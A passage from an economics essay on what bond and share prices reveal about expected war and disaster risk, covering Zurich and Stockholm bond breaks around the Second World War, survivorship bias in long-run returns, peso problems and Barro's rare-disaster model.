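German prices in Zurich have a similar problem. Frey and Kucher write that all five governments kept up their interest payments before the war, but this is hard to reconcile with Accominotti, Albers and colleagues (2024), who describe how Germany suspended payments in 1934 and then defaulted selectively, treating Swiss, Dutch and American bondholders worse than British and French ones. As a result, German bonds traded at much lower prices in continental Europe and the United States than in London, so their low price in Zurich partly reflected Germany's treatment of its Swiss creditors. That kind of discount was already several years old by March 1939, so it casts more doubt on the level of German prices than on their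 sudden fall that month.

Another objection is that Frey and Kucher matched breaks to events after they had found the breaks, and the 1930s had many events to choose from. They link the rise in German bonds in the summer of 1936 to the Berlin Olympics, which made the regime look peaceable, but Germany's economic recovery seems at least as plausible a cause. They link the French break of May 1936 to the occupation of the Rhineland two months earlier, but the Popular Front, a left-wing alliance that many investors feared, also won the French election that May. They found no event to explain the Belgian fall of September 1937 or a French fall in January 1946.

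A rough calculation suggests that luck is a poor explanation for how many breaks match major events. Frey and Kucher list sixteen such events, from Hitler's rise to the Potsdam Conference of 1945. A month picked at random from their main period has about a 28% chance of falling within one month of a listed event, so luck alone would match about 7 of the 24 breaks that the test found in the five national series. In fact 21 match, or 19 if we drop the Olympics. The count somewhat overstates the method's success, because five of the 24 breaks match the same event, the outbreak of war.

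The Munich crisis was the most dangerous moment of 1938 but is missing from the table, perhaps because the data are monthly and the panic and relief, which both came in September, could have cancelled out. The records are also thinner for the war years. Annual trading in foreign government bonds fell from about 18 billion Swiss francs in 1937 to 3.5 billion in 1943, at 1999 prices. Nobody in Zurich traded French or Belgian bonds between May 1940 and February 1941, so the falls of 31% and 35% that Frey and Kucher report for the German invasion compare prices nine months apart.

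### Did the Nordic countries see it coming?

Historians have generally held that few people in the Nordic countries felt threatened before the war reached them. One writes that when sirens woke people in Oslo on the night of the German invasion in April 1940, many were annoyed because they thought it was another drill. *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (Waldenström and Frey, 2006) compares this view with government bond yields in Copenhagen, Helsinki, Oslo and Stockholm from January 1938 to December 1940. It uses a break test by the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, which divides a series into flat levels, much like the eight-month example above, and also estimates how many levels there are.

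Stockholm is the most useful of the four markets, because Sweden stayed neutral and its investors could trade their neighbours' bonds even after an invasion. The main breaks there, in percentage points of yield, were these:

| Date and event | Danish bonds | Norwegian bonds | Finnish bonds | Swedish bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 1939: Nazi–Soviet pact, invasion of Poland | +1.36 | +2.01 | +8.62 | +0.66 |
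| December 1939: after the Soviet attack on Finland | +2.15 | +1.76 | +20.83 | +0.44 |
| March 1940: Finland makes peace | | | −12.98 | |
| April 1940: Germany invades Denmark and Norway | +3.61 | +3.33 | | +0.15 |

So investors in Stockholm saw a danger to Denmark and Norway seven months before the German invasion, when most people there supposedly felt safe. *Using Financial Markets to Analyze History* (Frey and Waldenström, 2007) concludes that contemporaries partly anticipated the invasion of Norway. *Did Nordic Countries Recognize the Gathering Storm of World War II?* (Waldenström and Frey, 2008), the published version of the Nordic study, also disputes parts of the standard history. But these investors had little foresight before August 1939, and most of the alarm came once Europe was already at war. The only notable earlier break was a rise in Danish bond yields in Stockholm in late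 March 1939, after Germany invaded Czechoslovakia.

Investors in Oslo grew calmer less than four weeks before Germany invaded Norway. The yield on Norwegian bonds there fell by 0.55 percentage points in mid-March 1940, after Finland and the Soviet Union made peace. Investors in Stockholm showed no such relief about Norway.

Waldenström and Frey estimate how likely investors thought an attack was by dividing the yield just before each invasion by the peak yield just after it. For Norwegian bonds in Stockholm, this is 7% divided by 13%, a chance of 54%. They get 40% for Denmark and about a third for Finland. The method is crude, because it would assign a war risk of 31% (4% divided by 13%) even to a perfectly safe bond that yielded 4%.

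Comparing prices is better. Suppose a Norwegian bond paid 4% a year for ten more years and would have traded at 100 without any threat of war. It would have cost about 79 at the 7% yield before the invasion, and about 51 at the 13% yield afterwards. The bond had therefore lost 21 of the eventual 49 points before the invasion, which implies a 43% chance of war. For a bond that paid interest for ever, the same calculation gives 62%. Investors' dislike of risk may have inflated these figures, and a panic after the invasion may have lowered them by exaggerating the loss. With those reservations, investors in Stockholm seem to have thought an attack on Norway about as likely as not.

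The size of a yield change is a less reliable guide. In early September 1939, the yield on Finnish bonds rose by 0.62 points in Helsinki and by 8.62 points in Stockholm. Investors in the two cities are very unlikely to have disagreed that much about the chance of war. In a separate study of Danish bonds, Waldenström found that such gaps arose mainly because governments tend to treat foreign bondholders worse than their own citizens. The rise in Stockholm therefore reflects both the chance of war and the chance that Finland would stop paying Swedish bondholders before Finnish ones.

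The Stockholm prices also have gaps in some of the most important weeks, for Finnish bonds in December 1939 and for Norwegian bonds in April and May 1940. Waldenström and Frey filled these gaps by drawing a straight line between the nearest known prices, which makes the exact size of the jumps in those months uncertain, though hardly their direction. Trading seems to have been regular outside the gaps. In a sample of daily price lists from 1938 and 1940, investors in Stockholm traded the bonds of all four countries, but seldom Norwegian ones after April 1940.

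Central banks sometimes buy their government's bonds to hold yields down. Such buying would have hidden investors' fear, so it cannot explain why yields rose, and the Danish central bank added only slightly to its holdings in the second half of 1939. A general rise in interest rates cannot explain the increase either, since Waldenström and Frey got much the same results when they measured Nordic yields against American, British and Swiss ones.

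### Returns after 1939

In 1938, a London investor who expected war and remembered the last one would have known to sell British shares and buy American ones, especially since German bombers could reach London but not New York. The Economist gave similar advice that October, suggesting that carefully chosen gold-mining shares or American industrial ones might protect an investor better than British shares in general.

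He would have done better to keep his money in Britain. By Ferguson's figures, which include dividends and allow for inflation, between 1939 and 1948 British shares averaged 50% above their 1938 level, and American shares 25% above it. British government bonds also beat American ones, by 11% to 6%. During the war, from September 1939 to May 1945, an index of British shares rose by 63%, while the Dow Jones index rose by 6% in pounds. British shares also did better than gold.

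Commodities were just as misleading. The price of aluminium tripled during the First World War but fell during the Second, when governments controlled raw material prices much more tightly.

Ferguson takes this as evidence that the lessons of one war are a poor guide to the next. In his comment on the paper, Eichengreen offered a simpler explanation. If British investors had foreseen the war, British shares would already have been cheap in the late 1930s and had less far to fall. Americans may have underestimated the chance that their country would have to fight, which would have left American shares too expensive. In that case, an investor who expected war and moved his money to New York in 1938 did so too late to profit.

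Wartime share prices may also be a poor measure of what investors believed. Rey pointed out that shares rose until 1945 in every market Ferguson examined, including Germany's. Either investors in each country expected their side to win, or hardly anyone could trade. Lawrence Summers added that when rationing leaves people little to buy, they may have to save more than they want to, and their savings then push up share prices whatever they think of the war.

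Even investors who expected Germany to lose could not tell what its bonds would be worth afterwards. In December 1945 the bonds traded in Zurich at 21% of face value, and they later fell as low as 15%, because nobody knew whether a new German government would accept the old one's debts. According to Frey and Kucher, West Germany began to pay its Swiss creditors again in August 1953, and by the end of 1955 the bonds were back at face value. A buyer at the end of 1945 could have sold ten years later for almost five times the price, but investors who had held the bonds throughout got no compensation for the interest Germany failed to pay during the war.

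## What do long-run returns hide when some markets were wiped out?

Anyone who bought German bonds in Zurich at the end of 1945 had made a large profit ten years later. Holders of Russian government bonds after 1917 and Chinese shares after 1949 never recovered their losses. A study of long-run returns that uses only markets with unbroken records leaves out the Russian and Chinese losses, so its average return is too high. Economists call this error survivorship bias.

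Investors who held shares through the two world wars did well in New York and, in the end, in London. Their returns are a poor description of how investors in general fared, though people often cite them as a reason to stay calm about catastrophes.

### Markets that investors lost

The Bolshevik government defaulted on Russia's debts in February 1918. By then, according to Ferguson, the 5% bonds that Russia had issued in 1906 were trading below 45% of face value. During the 1920s, when creditors still hoped for a settlement, the bonds traded at around 20%. By the 1930s they were almost worthless.

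Buyers who paid 20% of face value for Russian bonds in the 1920s may have been making a reasonable bet. If they expected Russia to pay either in full or not at all, the price implied about a one-in-five chance of full payment (ignoring the wait and any risk premium), so a loss was likely even if they judged the odds correctly. They may also have expected a compromise that would pay a fifth of what Russia owed. Because the bonds lost their value slowly, a record of returns that stopped in 1925 would show a loss of about 80% instead of nearly 100%.

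Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) update the broadest record of long-run returns each year, most recently in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*. According to the trade publication Investment Officer, the worst losses in their data were total wipeouts in Russia in 1917 and 2022 and in China in 1949, and the destruction of German bonds by hyperinflation in 1922 and 1923.

Even these losses were not always complete. Germany reformed its currency in 1924, and later laws restored part of the value of bonds issued before the war. Most German companies that survived the crisis also drew up new accounts in gold marks, which gave shareholders back some of their capital. The Russian loss of 2022 was total for foreigners, who could no longer sell, but Russians kept trading in Moscow. A researcher who records each of these events as a total loss will sometimes be too pessimistic.

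Other markets closed for years and then came back. Tokyo's stock exchange shut in August 1945 and reopened in May 1949. In Germany, price controls and then defeat interrupted the record in the 1940s. Warsaw had no stock exchange from 1939 to 1991, and Budapest had none from 1948 to 1990. Communist governments had nationalized Polish and Hungarian companies, so the old shareholders had no claim to the new shares listed on the new exchanges.

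A gap like this can make a bad market look excellent. Suppose an index stands at 100 when an exchange closes and at 20 when it reopens five years later, then grows by 10% a year for twenty years, to about 135. A study that starts at the reopening will report a return of 10% a year, but someone who held shares throughout earned 1.2%.

Real markets show the same pattern. In *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, Goetzmann (2000) describes his work with Philippe Jorion on "re-emerging" markets, which attracted foreign investors in the late twentieth century but were much older. For eleven of them, he and Jorion found prices from before the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, classed the market as open to investors. Returns averaged 1.3% a year before that date and 23.7% after it. Economic reform may explain much of the improvement, but Goetzmann advises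 investors to check that the reforms happened before relying on the later figure.

### A hundred markets with a 1% risk

Imagine 100 national stock markets. Each grows by 3% a year after inflation, and each faces a 1% chance every year of a revolution or lost war that destroys it completely. This 1% is the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already.

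The chance that a market survives for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 37 of the 100 markets should still exist. A historian who studies those 37 finds that each returned exactly 3% a year. But in the first year an investor could expect only

1.03 × 0.99 = 1.0197,

a return of just under 2%, and the same is true of every later year.

A difference of one percentage point a year becomes large over a century. An investor who put $1 into each market and left it there would have about $700 after 100 years, all of it in the surviving markets. If he had assumed that every market would return 3% a year, as the survivors did, he would have expected about $1,920. He was protected from losing everything because he invested in every market, but nearly two thirds of those who put all their savings into one market lost everything.

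The survivors' returns are perfectly steady, so anyone who measured risk by how much prices had moved would conclude that these markets were safe. These returns overstate the average across all markets by roughly the hazard rate multiplied by the share of value lost. If the disaster destroyed only half of a market's value, and the historian still dropped every market that was hit, the survivors' returns would be too high by about half a percentage point a year.

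### Why riskier survivors show higher returns

Real markets usually fall a long way before they fail, which creates a second distortion. Take two markets with an average expected gain of zero. Both indices start at 100, and either market closes for good if its index falls to 60. Each year, the index is equally likely to rise or fall, by 10 points in the calm market and by 40 in the volatile one.

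The calm market starts at 100, always survives both years, and ends at 120, 100 or 80, with an average of 100. The volatile market also starts at 100, but has a 50% chance of falling to 60 in the first year and closing. Otherwise it rises to 140 and ends the second year at 180 or 100. Volatile markets that survive end at 140 on average, so they appear to have returned 40% in two years, although the expected return when investors bought was zero.

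In *Survival*, Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) worked out the general case by modelling a share index that moves randomly around a trend and disappears if it touches a floor. The higher the floor, the more the survivors' past returns overstate what investors could have expected. Looking only at survivors also creates a false link between risk and return, as in the example, where only the volatile market seems to have rewarded investors. A historian who sees that risky markets earned more may think investors demanded compensation for risk, when the risky markets that did badly have dropped out of the data.

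Brown and colleagues found that the surviving markets' average returns were also higher early in the period than near the end. In the example, all of the 40% comes in the first year, when the market is in danger of closing, and the average return in the second year is zero.

Selection also makes recovery look more dependable than it was, because a market that falls and keeps falling is less likely to stay in the data than one that falls and rebounds. Goetzmann gives the example of British shares, which plunged in the early 1970s. They proved an excellent investment for anyone who bought at the bottom, but he doubts that anyone can ever know whether the recovery was certain. In *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2025*, Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2025) report that American shares took until February 1945 to recover from the Wall Street Crash of 1929. They conclude that patience has been valuable,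 but it would have gained shareholders in St Petersburg nothing.

Event studies can have the same problem. Brown and colleagues point out that companies in financial distress may seem to do well after announcing their earnings partly because the ones that did not survive the announcement are missing. They also show that how researchers choose their sample is enough to explain why share prices rise before a stock split. This concerns only the months before the split, so it does not undermine Fama and colleagues' finding that prices quickly reflect the news of a split.

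### Thirty-nine markets

Most of what economists believed about long-run share returns came from the United States, which has unusually good data but has also been unusually successful. *The worldwide equity premium* (Dimson, 2006) compares relying on the US record to forecasting Microsoft's share returns from the company's own past.

*Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) examines how unusual the American record was, using inflation-adjusted share indices for 39 countries going back to the 1920s. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year in real terms, more than in any other country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. Excluding dividends, $100 would have grown over 75 years to about $2,350 at the American rate and $182 at the median rate.

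The gap with American returns narrows if large economies count for more. Goetzmann reports that an index of the world outside the United States, weighted by the size of each economy, rose by 3.39% a year, less than a point below the American figure. At that rate $100 would have become about $1,220. The median shows how a typical country did, while the weighted index is closer to what an investor who spread money around the world would have earned. Goetzmann thinks a gap of one point is enough to make forecasts based on American returns too optimistic, but too small to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe investments.

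The 39 indices leave out dividends, which added more than 2% a year in the United States over the last fifty years of the period. The data begin in 1921, so even this broad sample misses the Russian loss.

Some of the difference between countries may be due to volatility. If a market gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next, its average annual return is zero, but its investors have lost a quarter of their money. Very volatile markets can therefore have low long-run growth even when their average annual return is respectable. *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, an NBER digest of an early draft, notes that American share prices were about as volatile as the average, so volatility probably explains little of the American lead over a typical country.

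### Could survivorship explain the equity premium?

Over the past century, American shares returned about 6 percentage points a year more than safe short-term lending. Economists could not explain with standard models why investors would demand so much extra return, a problem they call the equity premium puzzle. One proposed solution, which Barro developed from a 1988 article, is that investors feared rare economic disasters. But if the 6 points were mostly due to American good luck, investors may never have demanded such a large premium, and the puzzle would be smaller.

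Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, argue that survival cannot have had such a large effect. They derive a relationship between a market's chance of surviving and the bias in its measured return, and find that a large bias requires an unrealistically high chance of failure. The imaginary markets from earlier give a simple version of this argument:

| Yearly chance of total loss | Markets left out of 100 after a century | Overstatement of the yearly return |
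|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 37 | 1 point |
| 2% | 13 | 2 points |
| 6% | 0.2 | 6 points |

The hazard rate would have to be about 6% a year to produce the whole premium, and at that rate only one market in 500 would survive a century. Dimson and colleagues have continuous records since 1900 for 21 markets. Adding Russia and China gives roughly 2,800 years of market history with three total wipeouts, a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year. That is probably too low, because countries with continuous records are a selected group and the count leaves out the exchanges that communist governments closed in eastern Europe. But adding half a dozen lost markets would raise it only to about 0.3%.

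The premium is the return on shares minus the return on government bonds, which is another reason to doubt that wipeouts explain it. In Russia, investors lost both. If both go to zero, the survivors' record overstates both returns by a similar amount, and the difference between them hardly changes. German hyperinflation hurt bondholders more than shareholders, so leaving Germany out makes the premium look too small.

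In the most recent estimate, *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor?*, van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues (2025) attribute about a third of the American equity premium of the past century to survivorship bias, which is more than these wipeouts would suggest. The method appears in a working version by van Binsbergen, Hua and Wachter (2020), which covers 55 countries from 1920 to 2020 and includes dividends. They count a crash whenever a market loses more than 30% in a year, which is much more common than a wipeout. The share of years with a crash ranges from zero in some countries to more than a third in others.

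They ask what chance of a crash a sensible investor would have seen in the United States, knowing what had happened elsewhere. In the simplest form of their model, the estimate for a country is

(crashes in that country + α) / (years of data for that country + α + β),

where α and β stand for the experience of all the countries together, as if the investor had already watched a typical market for α + β years and seen α crashes. Suppose that α is 5 and β is 45. A country with 4 crashes in 100 years gets an estimate of 9/150, or 6%, instead of the 4% in its own record. A country with no crashes in only 23 years gets 5/73, or about 7%, instead of zero. The shorter a country's record, the more its estimate depends on the others. The full model also allows for periods in which crashes become more likely everywhere.

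For the United States, the investor's estimate fell further below the world average as the century went on. Van Binsbergen and colleagues conclude that two of the premium's six percentage points came from luck and learning. The luck was that Americans suffered fewer crashes than they had reason to expect. As the decades passed, investors learned from this, became less afraid and paid more for the same dividends. If that doubled share prices relative to dividends over a century, it would have added about 0.7% a year to returns, but new buyers could not count on it happening again.

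Nobody could have known in 1920 that the United States would be so fortunate. Argentina was then one of the world's ten richest countries and was growing faster than Canada or Australia, but its shareholders later earned poor returns. But the same working paper finds that American returns do not look exceptional after including dividends and adjusting for each market's sensitivity to world share prices. This is hard to reconcile with the 1999 data, in which the United States appeared to be the only winner. The later data cover more countries and a longer period, which may explain part of the difference.

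Li and Xu can be right about total failure even if a third of the premium was luck, because a market can have lucky returns without having come close to disappearing.

### Adding the lost markets back

To test the effect of the missing countries, Dimson, Marsh and Staunton added Austria, Russia and China to their world indices in their 2013 yearbook. They assumed that shareholders and domestic bondholders had lost everything in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949. The additions lowered the real return on the world bond index only slightly, from 1.75% to 1.70% a year.

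The change is small because these countries had a small share of the world's bonds and the calculation spreads each loss over more than a century. A difference of 0.05 percentage points a year for 113 years leaves an investor who owned bonds from every country about 5% poorer at the end, but someone who owned only Russian bonds lost far more.

Investors can also lose nearly everything in a market that stays in the data. In the 2025 yearbook, Dimson and colleagues put the average real return on government bonds across the 21 continuous markets at 0.9% a year since 1900, or 0.6% with Austria included. To lower the average that much, Austrian bonds must have lost at least 3% a year in real terms, which compounds to a loss of about 98% over 125 years.

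The 2026 edition has a world index of 90 markets, but its public summary does not repeat the comparison with and without Russia and China. The edition does compare developed with emerging markets, classing each country by its position at the time. Japan, though rich now, counts as emerging in the early 20th century. This avoids the survivorship bias of counting countries as developed because they later succeeded. Since 1900, emerging-market shares have returned 6.9% a year in dollars before inflation, against 8.5% for developed ones. A dollar invested in emerging-market shares grew to $4,404, compared with $28,402 in developed ones. Emerging-market bonds were ahead until the 1940s, when they collapsed.

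Even among developed countries, the American record understates the risk of holding shares. Aizhan Anarkulova, Scott Cederburg and Michael O'Doherty studied 39 developed markets from 1841 to 2019, including periods when trading was interrupted. They simulated a million 30-year histories by joining randomly drawn blocks of consecutive months, which preserves some of the tendency of bad months to follow one another. LeCompte, summarizing their 2020 draft, reports that an investor who held shares for 30 years had a 12.1% chance of losing money after inflation. With American data alone, the chance was close to zero.

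The difference in growth was much smaller. A dollar became $7.34 in the full sample and $8.03 in the American one. Correcting for survivorship therefore changes the estimated risk of a bad outcome far more than the estimated return.

### The losses that nobody could add back

In the 2026 yearbook, Dimson and colleagues compared an index of geopolitical threats with later returns on world shares and found no relationship, either a month or a year ahead. They add that extreme events do matter, since both world wars and the oil shock of 1973–74 were among the six worst episodes for large markets since 1900. These results don't justify ignoring war scares, because the world index survived every one of these events, and nobody would have been left to run the comparison if one of the threats had ended the world.

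Researchers could correct the record for Russia and China because people in other countries survived, kept the old price lists and knew what had happened to the shareholders. A historian with records of 100 markets, 63 of which failed within a century, could estimate that the risk of failure was about 1% a year. The world as a whole has only one record, and it can only show zero failures because nobody would survive to record one.

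That record is weak evidence of the size of the danger. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity would survive a century about 90% of the time, and with a risk of 1%, about 37% of the time. Surviving a century should therefore shift the odds towards the lower risk by a factor of only about 2.5. Philosophers disagree about whether even this shift is justified, because only people whose world survived can do the calculation.

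## What is a peso problem, and can it explain why markets look calm?

From 1954 until the end of August 1976, Mexico kept its currency at 12.50 pesos to the dollar. In the early 1970s, Mexican banks persistently paid more interest on peso deposits than American banks paid on dollar deposits. Anyone could have moved dollars to Mexico, collected the extra interest and changed the money back at the same rate, so investors who kept their savings in the United States seemed to be passing up an easy profit. Then the government let the peso float, and within days a dollar cost about 20 pesos.

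The extra interest had compensated for that risk. A peso problem arises when a price correctly reflects a possible event that does not occur in the period studied, so the price looks wrong. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that asset prices depend on unlikely outcomes as well as likely ones, and that an extreme possibility can make a sound market look flawed.

The fear was reasonable, given Mexico's record. Mexico had tried to fix its exchange rate five times since 1945 before the peg that collapsed in December 1994, and each of those attempts had ended in a large devaluation (Calvo and Mendoza, 1996).

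Economists often credit Milton Friedman with the name "peso problem". Kenneth Rogoff worked on the problem as a doctoral student at MIT, in an unpublished 1977 paper and then in his 1980 thesis, *Essays on expectations and exchange rate volatility*. The phrase was probably already in use by 1980, when William Krasker put it in quotation marks in an article's title.

### The odds behind an interest gap

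Suppose American banks pay 6% and Mexican banks pay 10%, and a devaluation would cut the peso's value by 40%. After a year, $100 deposited in the United States becomes $106. The same $100 deposited in Mexico becomes $110 if the peg holds and $66 if it breaks. The two deposits have the same average return if the chance of devaluation is one in eleven, or 9.1%. Dividing the 4-point interest gap by the 40% fall gives a quick approximation, 10% a year.

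With a 10% yearly risk of devaluation, the peg has a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. About one such peg in ten would last 22 years, as Mexico's did. Until the devaluation, depositors in Mexico would seem to be earning extra interest without risk. In this example, they would need about 14 years of that interest to make up for the eventual loss, so only those who deposited their money at least that long before the devaluation would come out ahead.

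Suppose an economist tests this market for efficiency after ten quiet years, using the common method of checking whether investors' forecast errors average zero. The peso deposit has beaten the dollar deposit by 4 points every year, so the test decisively rejects efficiency. Over a long enough period, there would be one loss of 40 points for every ten gains of 4, and the average would be zero, but no such loss has happened yet.

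Forward contracts fix today the rate for a later exchange of currencies. Krasker (1980), in *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, argued that the standard tests of these markets are not always valid when there is a small chance of an event that would move the exchange rate a long way. His example was trading between the mark and the pound during the German hyperinflation, when the possible event was a sudden end to the inflation. *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* describes a simple model in which rational investors make errors that look predictable, and forward prices can point in the wrong direction.

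An interest gap can also compensate depositors for risks other than devaluation. From 1977, Mexican banks paid 2 points more on dollar deposits than dollars earned in Europe, although a weaker peso would not directly reduce the dollars they owed. Depositors had to consider whether the government would let them withdraw their money. In 1982, according to Meza's chronology in *The History of Mexico*, the country devalued, defaulted, imposed capital controls and nationalized its banks. If one of the 4 points in the example compensates for these other risks, the implied chance of devaluation falls to about 7.5%.

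The same reasoning works for a change of policy. In 1979 the US Federal Reserve stopped steering interest rates closely and let them swing widely. Lewis (1991), in *Was There a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, used the returns on dollar deposits of different lengths to estimate how likely investors thought the Federal Reserve was to go back to its old policy. The estimates were plausible, and the Federal Reserve did abandon the new policy in 1982. Before then, anyone comparing interest rates with what had actually happened would have thought investors kept making the same mistake.

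### A risk in the price and a risk left out

Two hypothetical countries have the same fixed exchange rate and the same 10% yearly risk of devaluation. Banks in the first pay 10% interest. Banks in the second pay 6%, the same as American banks, because depositors there have stopped thinking about devaluation. After ten years without a devaluation, the two exchange-rate charts look identical. The first country has a peso problem, and its depositors have earned an extra 4 points a year for bearing the risk. The second has a neglected risk, which is a real risk that investors leave out of prices or weigh too lightly, and its depositors have earned no extra interest for bearing it.

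A peso problem can explain why a premium that looks too high may be fair, but not why a market shows no premium. If spreads are narrow, either the danger is small or investors are neglecting it, unless something else is holding yields down. In late June 1914, Russian bonds yielded 0.8 percentage points more than consols in London. If investors expected to lose half their money in a default, that gap would compensate them for a default risk of at most 1.6% a year. They were being compensated for some risk, but they probably did not expect a ruinous war soon.

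A researcher can tell the two imaginary countries apart immediately by comparing their interest rates with those on dollar deposits, which carry no devaluation risk. Without such a comparison, a researcher can pool many countries and check whether the premiums cover the losses. In 200 years of data in total, a 10% yearly risk should produce about 20 devaluations and a 5% risk about 10, which is usually enough to tell which is closer to the truth. In 22 years of data from one country, the expected numbers are 2.2 and 1.1, and luck could easily account for the difference. Researchers can also test whether prices respond to news. Brussels share prices dipped when The Economist reported many threats of war, so they must have included some of the risk, though nobody can say whether they included enough.

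A premium does not prove that investors judged the risk well. *Peso Problems and Heterogeneous Trading* considers two explanations for puzzling returns on currencies and bonds. Investors may have been allowing for a shift that had not yet happened, or some traders may have held mistaken expectations. The paper rejects a simple model in which traders with mistaken expectations are always present, but it does not rule out other ways such traders could have affected returns.

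These methods all become weaker when a danger threatens every asset, because there is no safe deposit to compare with and there are no other cases to pool. Any premium has to show up in the general level of share returns and interest rates, which also depend on many other things. Some economists think the equity premium of 6 or 7 percentage points a year, like the Mexican interest gap, compensates investors for the risk of a rare, large loss. If so, the risk of catastrophe has been lowering share prices even when markets looked calm.

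### How rare disasters could explain share returns

A rare-disaster model explains asset prices with a small yearly chance of economic collapse. Thomas Rietz proposed the idea in 1988, three years after Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott described the equity premium puzzle. Critics thought Rietz needed disasters that were too large and too frequent. Barro (2006) responded in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* by counting 60 occasions across 35 countries when output per person fell by at least 15% during the century, which is a chance of 1.7% per country per year. The average fall was 29%.

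Leaving out ordinary fluctuations, and assuming that short-term government debt stays safe, his formula for the extra expected return on shares reduces to

premium = p × b × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1],

where p is the yearly chance of a disaster, b is the share of output that it destroys and γ measures dislike of risk. The first two terms, p × b, are the expected loss. The term (1 − b)^(−γ) is the multiplier from the first section .

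The table shows the premium with p at 1.7% and γ at 4, if every disaster were the same size.

| Fall in output | Multiplier | Premium on shares |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.9 | 0.2 points |
| 29% | 3.9 | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 16 | 12.8 points |
| 64% | 60 | 64 points |

Barro used the whole range of disasters, from 15% to 64%, and assumed that governments partly default in 40% of them, usually through inflation. He got a premium of 3.6 points. Companies also borrow, which makes their shares riskier, and a typical amount of debt raises the premium to 5.4 points. Without disasters, the same model gives a premium of less than a quarter of a point.

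Luck explains little of this result. Studying only countries that had escaped disaster would raise the measured premium by just 0.4 points. Most of the premium is a return that investors expected, and it would appear even in a record with a typical number of disasters. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found a larger role for luck.

Barro's model also makes it harder to treat high share prices as a sign of safety. Raising the yearly chance of disaster from zero to 1.7% lifts the price of a share from 9.7 to 19.6 times earnings, and a chance of 2.5% lifts it to 37 times. People who fear for the future want to save more, which drives up the price of almost everything they can save in. Over the same steps, the expected real interest rate on government bills falls from 12.7% to 3.5%, and then to −0.7%. This applies to a danger that threatens the whole world, but a danger to one country that trades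 freely with the others lowers that country's share prices.

Barro kept the chance of disaster constant, which doesn't explain why share prices move as much as they do. Later models by Xavier Gabaix and Jessica Wachter let the risk change over time. Suppose the safe real interest rate is 1% and dividends grow by 2% a year. With a premium of 5.4 points, shares sell for about 23 times their dividends. If the chance of disaster rises permanently from 1.7% to 2.5%, the premium in Barro's formula rises to 7.8 points. With the interest rate unchanged, share prices fall by 35%, to about 15 times dividends. This fall is far larger than the one in the North Korean example because investors now expect the higher danger every year.

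The same increase in danger therefore raises share prices in Barro's model and lowers them by a third in this calculation. The results differ because interest rates fall by different amounts. How far they fall depends on how willing people are to move spending from one year to another, and that willingness is hard to measure.

*Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011) extended the evidence to 40 countries and found that changes in the chance of disaster and in long-run growth can explain why share prices are so volatile. *Disaster Risk and its Implications for Asset Pricing* (Tsai and Wachter, 2015) surveys models that also account for several puzzles in bond and option prices. This is impressive for such a simple idea, but nobody observes the risk directly and it may change from month to month, so it can be made to fit a great many things.

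### Are the disasters large enough?

Barro's result depends heavily on the Second World War. Applying the formula to each of his 60 contractions shows that those from that war account for almost nine tenths of the disaster premium, and Germany and Greece alone account for more than a third. The Great Depression, Rietz's original example, accounts for about 5%.

The premium exists only if government debt holds its value better than shares in a disaster. It did in the Great Depression, when shares lost an average of 15.3% a year after inflation while bills gained 7.5%. But in the Second World War, shares lost 13.5% a year and bills lost 18%. Barro allows for default, but he assumes it is as likely in a mild disaster as in a terrible one. By his own reasoning, the defaults came in the 25 contractions in countries directly involved in a war, which include all of the largest contractions. If bills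 lose as much as shares in those 25 and nothing in the rest, the premium before accounting for company debt falls from 3.6 percentage points to about 0.6.

Ghosh and Julliard (2012) make a more formal challenge in *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* and answer "Probably not". They start from the possibility that disasters are missing from the American record by luck. Their test therefore lets bad years count for more than they would in an ordinary test, which weights every year equally. They keep the weights as close to equal as they can while looking for the γ at which investors would be content with the shares they hold.

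Ghosh and Julliard still needed a γ of 28.5 for 1929 to 2009, which includes the Great Depression. Economists usually consider 10 the highest reasonable value. At 28.5, a person whose spending had fallen by 10% would value an extra dollar 20 times as much as before. Ghosh and Julliard estimated a probability of under 2% that the true value is 10 or less, and an even lower probability using British data.

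They then asked whether the United States had been lucky to avoid something worse than the Depression. They replaced the Depression years in the American data with disasters from a collection of 58 episodes in 25 countries in which shares and the economy collapsed together. Such disasters would have to happen every 6 to 10 years to explain the premium with a reasonable γ, whereas Barro's figure of 1.7% a year means one every 59 years.

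Much of this disagreement is about whether to treat a collapse that lasted several years as a single shock. Barro does, and Ghosh and Julliard argue that his result depends on it. Suppose output falls by half and γ is 4. If the fall happens at once, the expression after p in the formula is 7.5. If the fall is spread evenly over four years and investors treat each year as a separate shock, the expression adds up to only 0.64 over the four years.

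Barro had anticipated the objection, and argued that when a war starts, investors know output is likely to keep falling for years, so the whole loss should affect prices at the start. He also recalculated the premium using periods of three and five years, adjusting the losses for the growth that would normally have taken place, and got 4.6 and 3.8 points, both above his original 3.6. His argument seems fair for a war that everyone expects to be long, but it is less convincing for the Depression, since few people in 1929 knew that output would still be falling in 1932.

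Ghosh and Julliard also use the peso problem to argue against the theory. They constructed the set of disaster risks that would best explain the equity premium and used it to simulate many histories as long as the real one. Very few of these histories contained an equity premium puzzle, because disasters occurred so often in the simulated data. If the theory is right, then the puzzle in the real data was itself a rare event.

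### What insurance against collapse should cost

If investors fear collapse, they should pay well for contracts that protect against it. Ten of Barro's 60 contractions were 45% or larger, a rate of one per country every 350 years. With γ at 4, the multiplier for these ten averages about 30. A contract that paid $1 whenever such a collapse began should therefore cost almost 9 cents a year, although its average payout would be less than a third of a cent a year.

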